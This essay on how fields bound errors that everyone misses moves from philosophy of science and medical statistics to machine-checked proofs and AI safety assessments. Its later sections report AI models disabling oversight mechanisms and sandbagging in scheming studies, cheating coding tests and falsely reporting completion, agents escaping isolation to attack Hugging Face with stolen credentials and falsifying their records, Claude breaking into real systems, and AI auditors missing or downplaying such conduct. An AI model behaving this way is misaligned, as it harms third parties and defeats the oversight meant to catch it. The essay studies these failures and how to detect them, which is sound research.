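The philosopher Helen Longino argues in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that data support a theory only in combination with background assumptions. When everyone in a field shares an assumption, they tend not to notice it, so she thinks the field needs criticism from people who don't share it and can point it out. One of her examples concerns the stone tools of early humans. Anthropologists who assumed that hunting by men had driven human evolution saw the tools as hunting equipment. Others, who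 gave more weight to gathering by women, thought the same stones could have been used to dig up and prepare plants, and the stones alone were not enough to show which interpretation was right.

In Longino's view, a scientific community needs not only critics but also public places for criticism, standards that both sides accept, and a willingness to change its views in response. It must also judge arguments without regard to the social or political power of the people who make them. These conditions help explain why Perry had little effect. He published his argument in *Nature*, where everyone could read it, but Kelvin's authority still counted for more.

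Longino and Ballantyne disagree less than they seem to. Noticing a doubtful assumption usually takes less knowledge than finding a correct replacement, so an outsider may be right that a field has no good reason for a belief but wrong about what should replace it. Longino's argument is strongest for criticism that questions an assumption, while Ballantyne's warning applies mostly to criticism that proposes a replacement. Neither philosopher can tell a field in advance which outsiders lack its blind spot.

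### Talking apes and scheming AI

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticizes AI safety research by comparing studies of "scheming" by AI models with psychology's failed attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means secretly and strategically pursuing goals that the model's developers did not intend. The critics are only partly outsiders, since they work at the UK AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of AI.

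The ape studies seemed very successful at first. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. A gorilla named Koko was said to know more than 1,000. The psychologist Herbert Terrace initially had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, whom he named Nim Chimpsky. But when he recorded Nim's sessions and analyzed them statistically, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

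Summerfield and colleagues blame several problems across the whole field. The researchers badly wanted a positive result, and some had raised the animals like their own children. They relied on striking anecdotes and rarely used control conditions. They also had no clear theory of what would count as language, so they did not test more ordinary explanations, such as that an ape would keep making signs until it got food. Because laboratories shared these habits, several could make the same mistake and appear to confirm one another.

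The paper finds similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one experiment it reviews, researchers told models to achieve their goal at all costs, then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. The models sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism to protect the original goal. They may have been scheming, or they may just have been following an unusually forceful instruction, much as Nim responded to his trainers. In another experiment, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This shows that a model can hide what it knows, but not that it tends to do so without being asked.

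The criticism is fairly strong evidence about research methods. Psychologists have long experience of mistaking prompted behavior for understanding, and these critics have no obvious wish to play down the danger. They write that they want better methods because they take the risks seriously. The criticism is much weaker evidence about whether AI models scheme, because the paper reviews existing experiments and adds no new data on how models behave. It concludes that the studies do not justify strong claims "either way", so it gives no more support to the view that models are harmless than to the view that they are dangerous.

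The comparison with apes also has limits. Terrace had one chimpanzee and could not raise it again under different conditions, whereas AI researchers can run the same model thousands of times and change one sentence of its instructions. This lets them test many of the more mundane explanations directly, as Betley and colleagues did when they trained models on secure code and on insecure code that users had asked for. For some safety purposes, the explanation also matters less than it did for apes. A chimpanzee that signs only to get food has not learned a language, but a model that disables an oversight mechanism has removed a safeguard whether it was scheming or following instructions too literally. The explanation still matters for predicting what the model will do when nobody tells it to pursue a goal at all costs.

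## Procedures that claim to bound what everyone misses

An outside critic may notice a doubtful assumption, but anyone who has to approve a drug, switch on a particle collider or release a program also needs to know how bad the remaining errors could be. Several procedures are supposed to put an upper limit on this, even for errors that nobody has identified. The proof about pairs of claims showed that the checkers' verdicts alone cannot provide such a limit, so each procedure has to rely on something besides those verdicts.

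### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A surgeon who has performed a new operation 300 times without a serious complication can't conclude that the risk is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule they credit to Hanley. If n patients have had no complication and n is more than 30, the risk is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. For this surgeon, the upper limit is 3/300, or 1%.

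The rule follows from the chance of a clean record. If each operation carries a risk p, the chance of n operations without a complication is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n,

and any higher risk would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time.

Software tests can make n very large. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct. Another AI agent ran the program on altered inputs 105,823,818 times and found no memory errors in its own code. By the rule, the chance of such an error on a similar input is at most about 1 in 35 million.

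The rule counts only failures that somebody notices. If people notice a fraction d of them, the chance of an apparently clean record is (1 − pd)ⁿ, and the limit becomes 3/(nd). If most patients with complications go to a different hospital and the surgeon hears of only one in four, the limit is 4%, not 1%. If the surgeon hears of only one in 100, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. Nobody notices a failure in a shared blind spot, so d is zero and the rule gives no limit.

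We can't learn d from the surgeon's records, but we could estimate it by following up a random sample of patients. For reviewers, we can estimate d by planting errors, though only for the kinds of errors people think to plant. In the lean-zip test, d was probably high for memory errors, which the testing tools were designed to catch, and probably close to zero for files unpacked with the wrong contents, which the proofs were supposed to rule out.

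People can also go wrong by treating the limit as an estimate. If a new operation has caused no deaths in 60 patients and the old one kills 1%, the limit for the new one is 5%. A cautious hospital that compared 5% with 1% would keep the old operation, though the new one may well be safer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that this kind of caution can backfire. Bayesian estimates that start from ignorance don't settle the matter either, because two common ways of representing ignorance give 1.6% and 0.8% here, which would lead to opposite choices. The paper recommends using whatever else is known, such as the results of similar operations.

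Adding up several limits exaggerates the risk further, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also notes. If ten parts of a machine have each passed 3,000 trials, the limit on each part's risk of failure is 1 in 1,000, and the ten limits add up to 1 in 100. But if the parts fail independently, the same trials support a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the whole machine.

### Questions whose answer is "no effect"

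Medical researchers more often have a study that does show an effect, and need to know how much of it is bias. People who choose to have a flu vaccine, for example, may be healthier or more careful than people who don't, which would make the vaccine look better than it is. According to *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, Jackson and colleagues also examined hospital admissions for injury, which a flu vaccine can't plausibly prevent. If vaccinated people have fewer of these admissions too, something other than the vaccine is causing the difference. Epidemiologists call such an outcome a negative control, and Marc Lipsitch and colleagues set out the general method in 2010.

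A single control can reveal a bias, and dozens can show how large the biases usually are. Martijn Schuemie and colleagues proposed using them to correct a study's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. As *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* explains, researchers put many exposures that could not plausibly cause the disease through the same analysis as the one they care about. Each should give a relative risk (RR) of about 1, which means no effect. If the logarithms of the results have an average bias μ and the bias varies with standard deviation τ, the corrected test statistic is

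z = (ln RR − μ) / √(τ² + s²),

where s is the usual standard error for the drug in question.

In a hypothetical example, a study finds that a drug raises the risk of a disease by half (RR = 1.5, s = 0.15). Without correction, z is 2.7 and the p-value is 0.007. If drugs known to be harmless give a μ of 0.10 and a τ of 0.20, z falls to 1.2 and the p-value rises to 0.22. The finding is no longer statistically significant, even though nobody has identified the bias.

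This works only if the controls have the same bias as the real question. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* examined whether a group of antibiotics damages the body's main artery. Its 38 control drugs included vitamin C, an acne treatment and another antibiotic, cefprozil. If infections themselves damage the artery, patients taking cefprozil would show some of that bias, but patients using the acne treatment would not.

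Researchers must also be right that the controls have no effect. *Evaluation of disability in patients exposed to fluoroquinolones* chose 45 control conditions using published studies, product labels and reports of side effects. *A curated and standardized adverse drug event resource* also treats searching side-effect reports as an essential step. If doctors had all overlooked a real harm among the controls, the analysis would count that harm as bias and become too lenient toward other drugs.

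Negative controls cannot expose an analysis that misses every effect. If a computer error had scrambled the records of which patients took which drugs, every drug would appear to have a relative risk of about 1, and all the negative controls would give the expected result. Researchers therefore also use positive controls, which have known, nonzero effects, to correct the range of uncertainty around an estimate. *Negative controls* points out that two opposite biases can also cancel out in a control. A control can also have a bias that the main question doesn't.

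*Negative controls and how to use them* describes a way to subtract a hidden bias with two kinds of control, an outcome that the treatment can't affect and an exposure that can't affect the outcome being studied. In an invented example, vaccinated people have 10 fewer flu admissions and 4 fewer injury admissions per 1,000 than unvaccinated people. Among people with the same vaccination status, those with a tetanus booster have 3 fewer flu admissions and 2 fewer injury admissions per 1,000. The booster prevents neither, so these differences must come from a hidden trait, such as carefulness, that affects flu admissions 1.5 times as much as injury admissions. The trait therefore explains 6 of the 10 fewer flu admissions among vaccinated people (1.5 times the 4 fewer injury admissions), and the vaccine explains the other 4.

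Nobody has to name the trait, but the calculation assumes that a single trait affects both comparisons, with the same 1.5 ratio in each. If vaccinated people also live farther from crowded cities, and so catch less flu without having fewer injuries, the calculation will attribute that reduction in flu to the vaccine.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion gives the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the possibility that it isn't. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound,

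P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

Suppose the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the report's figure of one in a billion, so the total risk is about a thousand times that figure. A more precise calculation that lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

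Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate roughly how often arguments are flawed. Journals in one large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum for serious flaws, because a journal retracts a paper only after someone has noticed the flaw. For example, biologists thought for more than 30 years that humans had 48 chromosomes instead of 46, and that mistake would not have counted toward any recorded error rate until someone counted correctly.

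There is even less evidence for the other number, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The formula therefore corrects an estimate that was clearly too low, but its result is not a true upper limit.

One of their examples is the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that the collider might create "strange matter", which would convert the whole Earth into strange matter too. Physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to calculate that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

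The argument did have a flaw. Physicists had pointed out that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature all the time, and the Earth is still here. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that people would observe this however dangerous such collisions were, because nobody would be left to observe a planet that had not survived. In the 3/n rule, this means d is zero. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and got an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year, though their correction depends on a complicated model of how planets form.

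Ord and colleagues consider the objection that no risk could ever be acceptable because every argument might be wrong. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. This figure depends heavily on the flaws being independent. If their correlation is 0.3, the formula for the joint miss rate gives about 1 in 3,300, so the second argument would make the conclusion only about three times as safe.

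They also accept that their reasoning applies to their own paper. Even if the paper had a 90% chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion risk would still rise to about one in 10 million. The paper repeats the common mistake of blaming Kelvin's figure for the age of the Earth on his ignorance of radioactivity, but this doesn't affect the argument.

### How large a hidden bias would have to be

When nobody can estimate a number, analysts can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Ord and colleagues apply this to the Large Hadron Collider by supposing that people would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a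 flaw must be below 0.15%. They see no justification for such a low figure without further argument.

The best-known medical example concerns smoking. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that an inherited trait might lead people to smoke and also give them lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out how strong such a trait would have to be. If it multiplies the risk of cancer by k, and shares f₁ of smokers and f₀ of nonsmokers have it, then smokers' risk divided by nonsmokers' risk is

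[1 + f₁(k − 1)] / [1 + f₀(k − 1)].

This ratio never exceeds f₁/f₀, however large k is. Smokers had about nine times the risk of lung cancer, so a trait that fully explained the difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Even if 90% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers had the trait, and it made cancer ten times as likely, the ratio would be only 4.8.

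Smaller effects are much easier to explain away. For the drug that seemed to raise a risk by half, a trait that multiplied the risk by 2.3 could account for the whole effect if 75% of the drug's users and 25% of other people had it.

These calculations require no knowledge of the hidden trait, but they don't show whether it exists. Someone has to judge whether a trait that strong is plausible, and can compare it only with known traits. Several weaker biases could also add up to a strong one. Cornfield's argument was persuasive because a ninefold difference in an unknown trait would have been hard to believe and hard to overlook.

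### Proofs that a computer checks

Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in an argument's calculations from mistakes in its model or its underlying theory. A machine-checked proof removes nearly all mistakes of calculation and logic. Mathematicians write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. If the kernel works properly, it rejects any invalid step, however long the proof is and whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

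Even with a perfect kernel, users must trust the rules it applies. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) applies this to proofs that software is safe, which depend on the consistency of the rules they use. Many other theorems require a stronger assumption than consistency, because consistent rules can still prove false statements. In practice, bugs in the kernel are a more immediate concern.

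On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language, both accepted the proof, but it was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it was built to exploit two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, and an older version of nanoda checked that part but not a name inside it. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour later.

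A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. nanoda's developers had not, so its errors were separate from the kernel's. Using checkers with separate errors protects well against accidents, since an ordinary mistake is unlikely to get past both. It protects much less against an AI model or a person that keeps trying until a proof passes, because one suitable combination of errors is enough. The release note from Lean (2026) advises anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update both programs.

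In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, the logician Lawrence Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that the independent checker nanoda had caught all of them. This is good evidence for having a second checker, but the search looked for weaknesses only in the kernel. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* mentions three more kernel bugs that AI testing found later.

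Kernel bugs are rare compared with mistakes in the statement being proved. A kernel can verify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 6 − 20 comes out as 0. Karazoupis deliberately used this kind of subtraction in place of an exact equation, which made 3 + 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 up. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, and a seventh kernel would have too. The solution was wrong for every one of the 999,998 numbers tested except 6.

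Honest mistakes of this kind are common. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 theorems in Lean by hand and had experienced mathematicians review each one. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of them. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problem statements, including several versions of the same collections. They confirmed 398 defects, such as false theorems and assumptions that contradict each other.

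Trying to prove a statement catches some of these mistakes. A post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so it has no valid proof. In *AI4SLT* (2026), an AI agent reviewed its own work several times without noticing that three of its statements were false. It kept failing to prove them until a person constructed counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends rechecking a statement after repeated failures to prove it.

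There is no such warning when a mistake makes a statement easier to prove. In 2025 an AI system from the company Harmonic produced a correct Lean proof for a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, an online discussion started by Nguyễn (2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, pointed out that the problem had two versions and the system had solved the easier one. Buzzard's post reports that OpenAI supplied Lean code with 290 of the mathematics papers it released in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

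The written proof can also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that an AI translator can produce valid Lean code that does not follow the original argument. The kernel's check then gives readers of the written proof no assurance that its steps are right.

For software, the proof must also match the program in use. Symbolic Software (2026), a party to a dispute about the code, reports a real case like the rounding errors that reviewers A and B could not see. A formal specification of an encryption standard rounded numbers by adding 1,664 before dividing, when it should have added half the divisor. For one input, the specification gives 2,496 instead of the correct 1,665. A proof that a program met this specification would have certified the wrong rounding.

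The lean-zip test found two bugs, both outside the proofs. One was in the part of the program that reads archive files, which a 156-byte file could crash. The developers had proved nothing about that part. The other was in the software that runs every Lean program, which the proofs assumed to be correct.

### Whether every limit needs an outside fact

Contradictions between two checkers' verdicts can prove a minimum number of shared errors, so not every minimum depends on a fact from outside the checkers.

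Machine-checked proof is the hardest test of the claim for maximums, because the kernel is itself a checker. If the kernel works properly and its rules prove only true statements, any formal statement whose proof it accepts must be true. But accepting proofs can't establish that the kernel works. The lean4lean project aims to prove in Lean that it does, so a Lean checker has to verify that proof. Alston described the same circularity for the senses. People break the circularity by inspecting the kernel's code, testing the kernel with proofs they know to be invalid, and comparing it with kernels that other people have written.

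For maximums, then, the claim holds for all five procedures, except that some of them bring in an assumption instead of a fact.

| Procedure | What it limits | What comes from outside | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counting failures in use** | How often noticeable failures occur | A record of real use | The share of failures that people notice, and that future use will be similar |
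| **Negative controls** | Bias that the controls and the real question share | Questions whose answer is "no effect" | That the controls really have no effect and suffer the same bias |
| **Allowing for a flawed argument** | Overconfidence in a very low risk | Error rates of past arguments | The rate of errors nobody found, and the risk if the argument is wrong |
| **Sensitivity analysis** | Nothing, until someone sets a maximum for the hidden bias | A judgment of how large that bias could be | That unknown biases are no stronger than this maximum |
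| **Machine-checked proof** | Invalid steps between the formal assumptions and the formal statement | Inspection and testing of the kernel | The kernel, the rules it applies, and that the statement matches what people meant |

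## Safety assessments written by AI researchers

AI developers also want an upper limit on the chance that their next model is dangerous in a way everyone has missed. They increasingly use AI models to do the research behind that limit, and similar models to review it. Bowkis and colleagues, whose warning about correlated errors opened this subject, describe a possible future in which copies of one model work with human researchers on aligning its successor. Together they produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the successor is deployed and helps to assess the model after it.

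They argue that the assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if the first model is honest and nobody is sabotaging the work. One reason is that nobody can measure alignment directly. To see whether a powerful model would do serious harm given the chance, someone would have to give it the chance. Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as answers on honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal about behavior in real use. People often get such judgments wrong. A model trained to win their approval will learn to avoid the mistakes they notice, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones they miss.

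Models may also make mistakes that no human reviewer thinks to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an AI researcher names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested.

In most sciences, later events correct errors of judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon it. In alignment research, the event that reveals an error could be the release of a misaligned model, and by then it may be too late.

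The argument is mostly theoretical, though Bowkis and colleagues give some evidence that models produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of cases. People caught these errors, so we can't infer from these figures how many similar errors escape review.

### How sound studies can add up to a wrong assessment

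A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it has an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming in the next model, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose there is a 20% chance at the start that the model is scheming, which is odds of 0.25. If a paper's theory is right, its result is half as likely from a scheming model as from an honest one. If the theory is wrong, both would give that result equally often. Each paper correctly states that its theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. The odds of scheming after all ten papers are then

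ten separate theories: 0.25 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0006

one shared theory: 0.25 × (0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 0.025.

The chance of scheming is about 1 in 1,600 in the first case and 1 in 40 in the second. Ten more papers based on the shared theory would hardly change the second figure.

Some links between papers, such as a shared technique, are easy to find. Others may not appear when reviewers compare papers in pairs, as with the three checkers whose errors looked independent until someone compared all three. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once. A developer could keep the links simple by basing the assessment on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them, which might be another AI model.

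### Ten failures that researchers can measure

Some alignment problems are much easier to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten failures that already have public tests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model from another developer. They had up to 48 hours, and each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents saw their scores on three to five tests and tried to raise them.

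A further test, hidden from the agents, measured whether the improvement carried over. The best-scoring method beat the original model on this test for all ten failures. The table shows six of them. The middle column shows what share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the best method closed on the visible tests.

| Failure | Gap closed | How the hidden test differed |
|---|---|---|
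| **Reward hacking** (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games |
| **Deception** | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
| **Prompt injection** (obeying instructions planted in data) | 79% | The model was using software tools |
| **Privacy violations** | 57% | Another part of a visible test, on a European privacy law |
| **Power seeking** | 41% | Other games from a visible test |
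| **Sycophancy** (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | New questions, with repeated pressure from the user |

The hidden tests could expose a method that had only taught a model to handle particular questions, a real danger because methods developed against a single visible test did not generalize. But the hidden tests for privacy and power seeking came from the same collections as some of the visible ones, so any mistake in how good behavior was defined in those collections would affect both. The researchers inspected about 25 examples from each test before accepting it. Even if they recognized every fault they saw, they would miss a fault that affects one example in 20 28% of the time.

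The researchers also ran Petri, an audit in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behavior and another judges the response. Petri could reveal whether the improvements were limited to the format of the public tests. The retrained models did better on almost every type of failure. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. If Claude models share a blind spot for some kind of deception, the research agents, the auditor and the judge could all miss that deception.

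In the study Chen and colleagues report, the researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. All ten winning methods passed, although the score for following instructions fell in every case, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error. Ten drops in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance than one, but the rule missed this pattern because it applied to each method separately.

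Another Claude model searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. The true number could be higher, since the search counts only cheating that Claude recognizes.

The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that agents can produce many promising methods for people to refine. They do not treat it as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

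However, a large number of attempts does not guarantee independent ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, from a paper published in 2023. If that approach had a hidden flaw, nearly all the attempts would have had it too.

Chen and colleagues argue that their setting avoids much of the danger Bowkis and colleagues describe, because a test, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a method works. This argument is good for these ten failures, although people chose the tests and language models graded some of them. The argument does not cover failures that nobody has written a test for, which Chen and colleagues list as the first of three ways the approach could go wrong.

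### Why some researchers think alignment looks increasingly solvable

Optimists start from how models behave now. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He considers it a close call whether he would rather trust what Claude 3 Opus or an average person would want on full reflection, but he remains very worried about future models.

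Those who are more optimistic point out that a newly trained language model is neither aligned nor misaligned until developers shape its character. Researchers who want a misaligned model to study usually have to work hard to produce one, and further training has often removed the misalignment. Emergent misalignment is a partial counterexample, since nobody intended it.

Optimists also say that they rely on several kinds of evidence: fixed tests, tools for examining a model's internal activity, investigations by researchers, and use by millions of people every day. They expect people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, and to correct recurring errors by changing the agents' instructions. On this view, developers only need an AI researcher about as good as a human one, which can then work on how to align systems far more capable than people.

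Chen and colleagues ran an early test of whether a weaker model can align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

This result is a reason for optimism about failures that an audit can detect. The optimists' best argument about failures that an audit misses is the variety of evidence, because ordinary users are unlikely to miss everything that an AI auditor misses. But users can report only what they notice, and they might notice nothing if a model misbehaved only when it had an unusual opportunity.

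In an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The agents outperformed human researchers, but according to The Decoder, the gains disappeared in production.

### A safety assessment and its outside reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a real assessment of the kind Bowkis and colleagues have in mind. It concludes that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behavior generally is "very unlikely". It supports this conclusion with four claims, which concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models.

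These are different kinds of evidence, but they are not fully independent. The first is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed such a problem in the earlier models, but people would have looked for it with similar tests. The report acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken several claims at once. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which may find gaps in the reasoning but is poorly placed to find errors that it shares with the models under review.

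Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in an external review titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

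Their reason for agreeing will weaken as models become more capable. And because they doubt the methods, another finding of low risk from those methods would be weak evidence.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had little chance of noticing problems that Anthropic had not written down. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

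METR had much more access, including to extensive unpublished data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

### AI agents that investigate other AI agents

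Outside reviewers may still depend on similar AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages during a test of hacking skills. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had six days at OpenAI to study more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Many of these records were millions of words or word fragments long.

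The investigators delegated much of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model also used for about 5% of the attackers. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked parts by hand, but the excerpts were hard to understand without their context, so they often had to defer to the agents.

Some of their other checks had a more reliable basis. They chose 100 messages at random and searched the agents' records for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their records had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also reconstructed when each action happened, and compared their method's results with exact times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions. These checks gave good evidence that the records were nearly complete and the times roughly right, but did not test whether the AI analysts had understood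 what they read.

One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. A search for agents that had falsified their own records found 96 cases but missed others, including the agent that had started the main message board.

A second AI review could make an assessment worse. One attacker had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second, asked to review the same behavior, suggested that the first had made it sound too concerning. Wijk and colleagues found no specific evidence that the analysts were lying, but were not confident that they would have detected lies. They said the investigation would have been impossible in the available time without AI.

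Experiments with known answers suggest how much such analysts miss. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors on records that people had labeled for METR. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless records, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability). If 10 of 1,000 records contained sandbagging, such an auditor would find about eight, miss about two and raise about 50 false alarms. Misbehavior that fooled the human labelers would count as harmless, so the true miss rate could be higher.

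### Making gaps, surprises and disagreement usable

AI developers have access to all three indirect signals, but somebody has to be in a position to notice them. Anthropic found a gap in its own search partly because it had to prepare material for outsiders. In July 2026, after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 records, it disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling records for METR in August realized the search had missed a set of tests with internet access. Those tests contained a fourth case.

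Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged. The scan found the four known cases again and no others as serious. This is some evidence that the scan worked, but one that caught only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. An AI-assisted search had originally found three of the four, so they were probably easier than average for Claude to recognize.

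A developer could make such gaps easier to notice by keeping a register, independent of the later search, that lists every test before it runs and the systems the test can reach. Staff could then compare the register with the records the search covered. For research papers, the developer could record which errors each reviewer found before the reviewers share their findings. The overlap between reviewers would help staff estimate how many errors remain, but only planted errors or people who work differently would reveal a blind spot that all the reviewers share.

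A surprising result is usable only if someone has recorded what they expected. Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method in a short paper and locked the paper before anyone saw the score, so that the agent could not change its explanation afterward. They did not require a forecast. If the agents had also given a range they thought 90% likely to contain the score, about 160 of the 1,601 scores should have fallen outside their ranges. A much larger number would have shown that the agents misunderstood their own methods.

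Human researchers should make separate forecasts, because agents with the same training may all predict the same results. People also need to see the unexpected results themselves. If an AI analyst reads them first, it may explain them away, much as GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the attackers' point of view. Forecasts can reveal mistakes only about what the tests measure. If a scheming model behaved well whenever it recognized a test, its scores would match everyone's forecasts.

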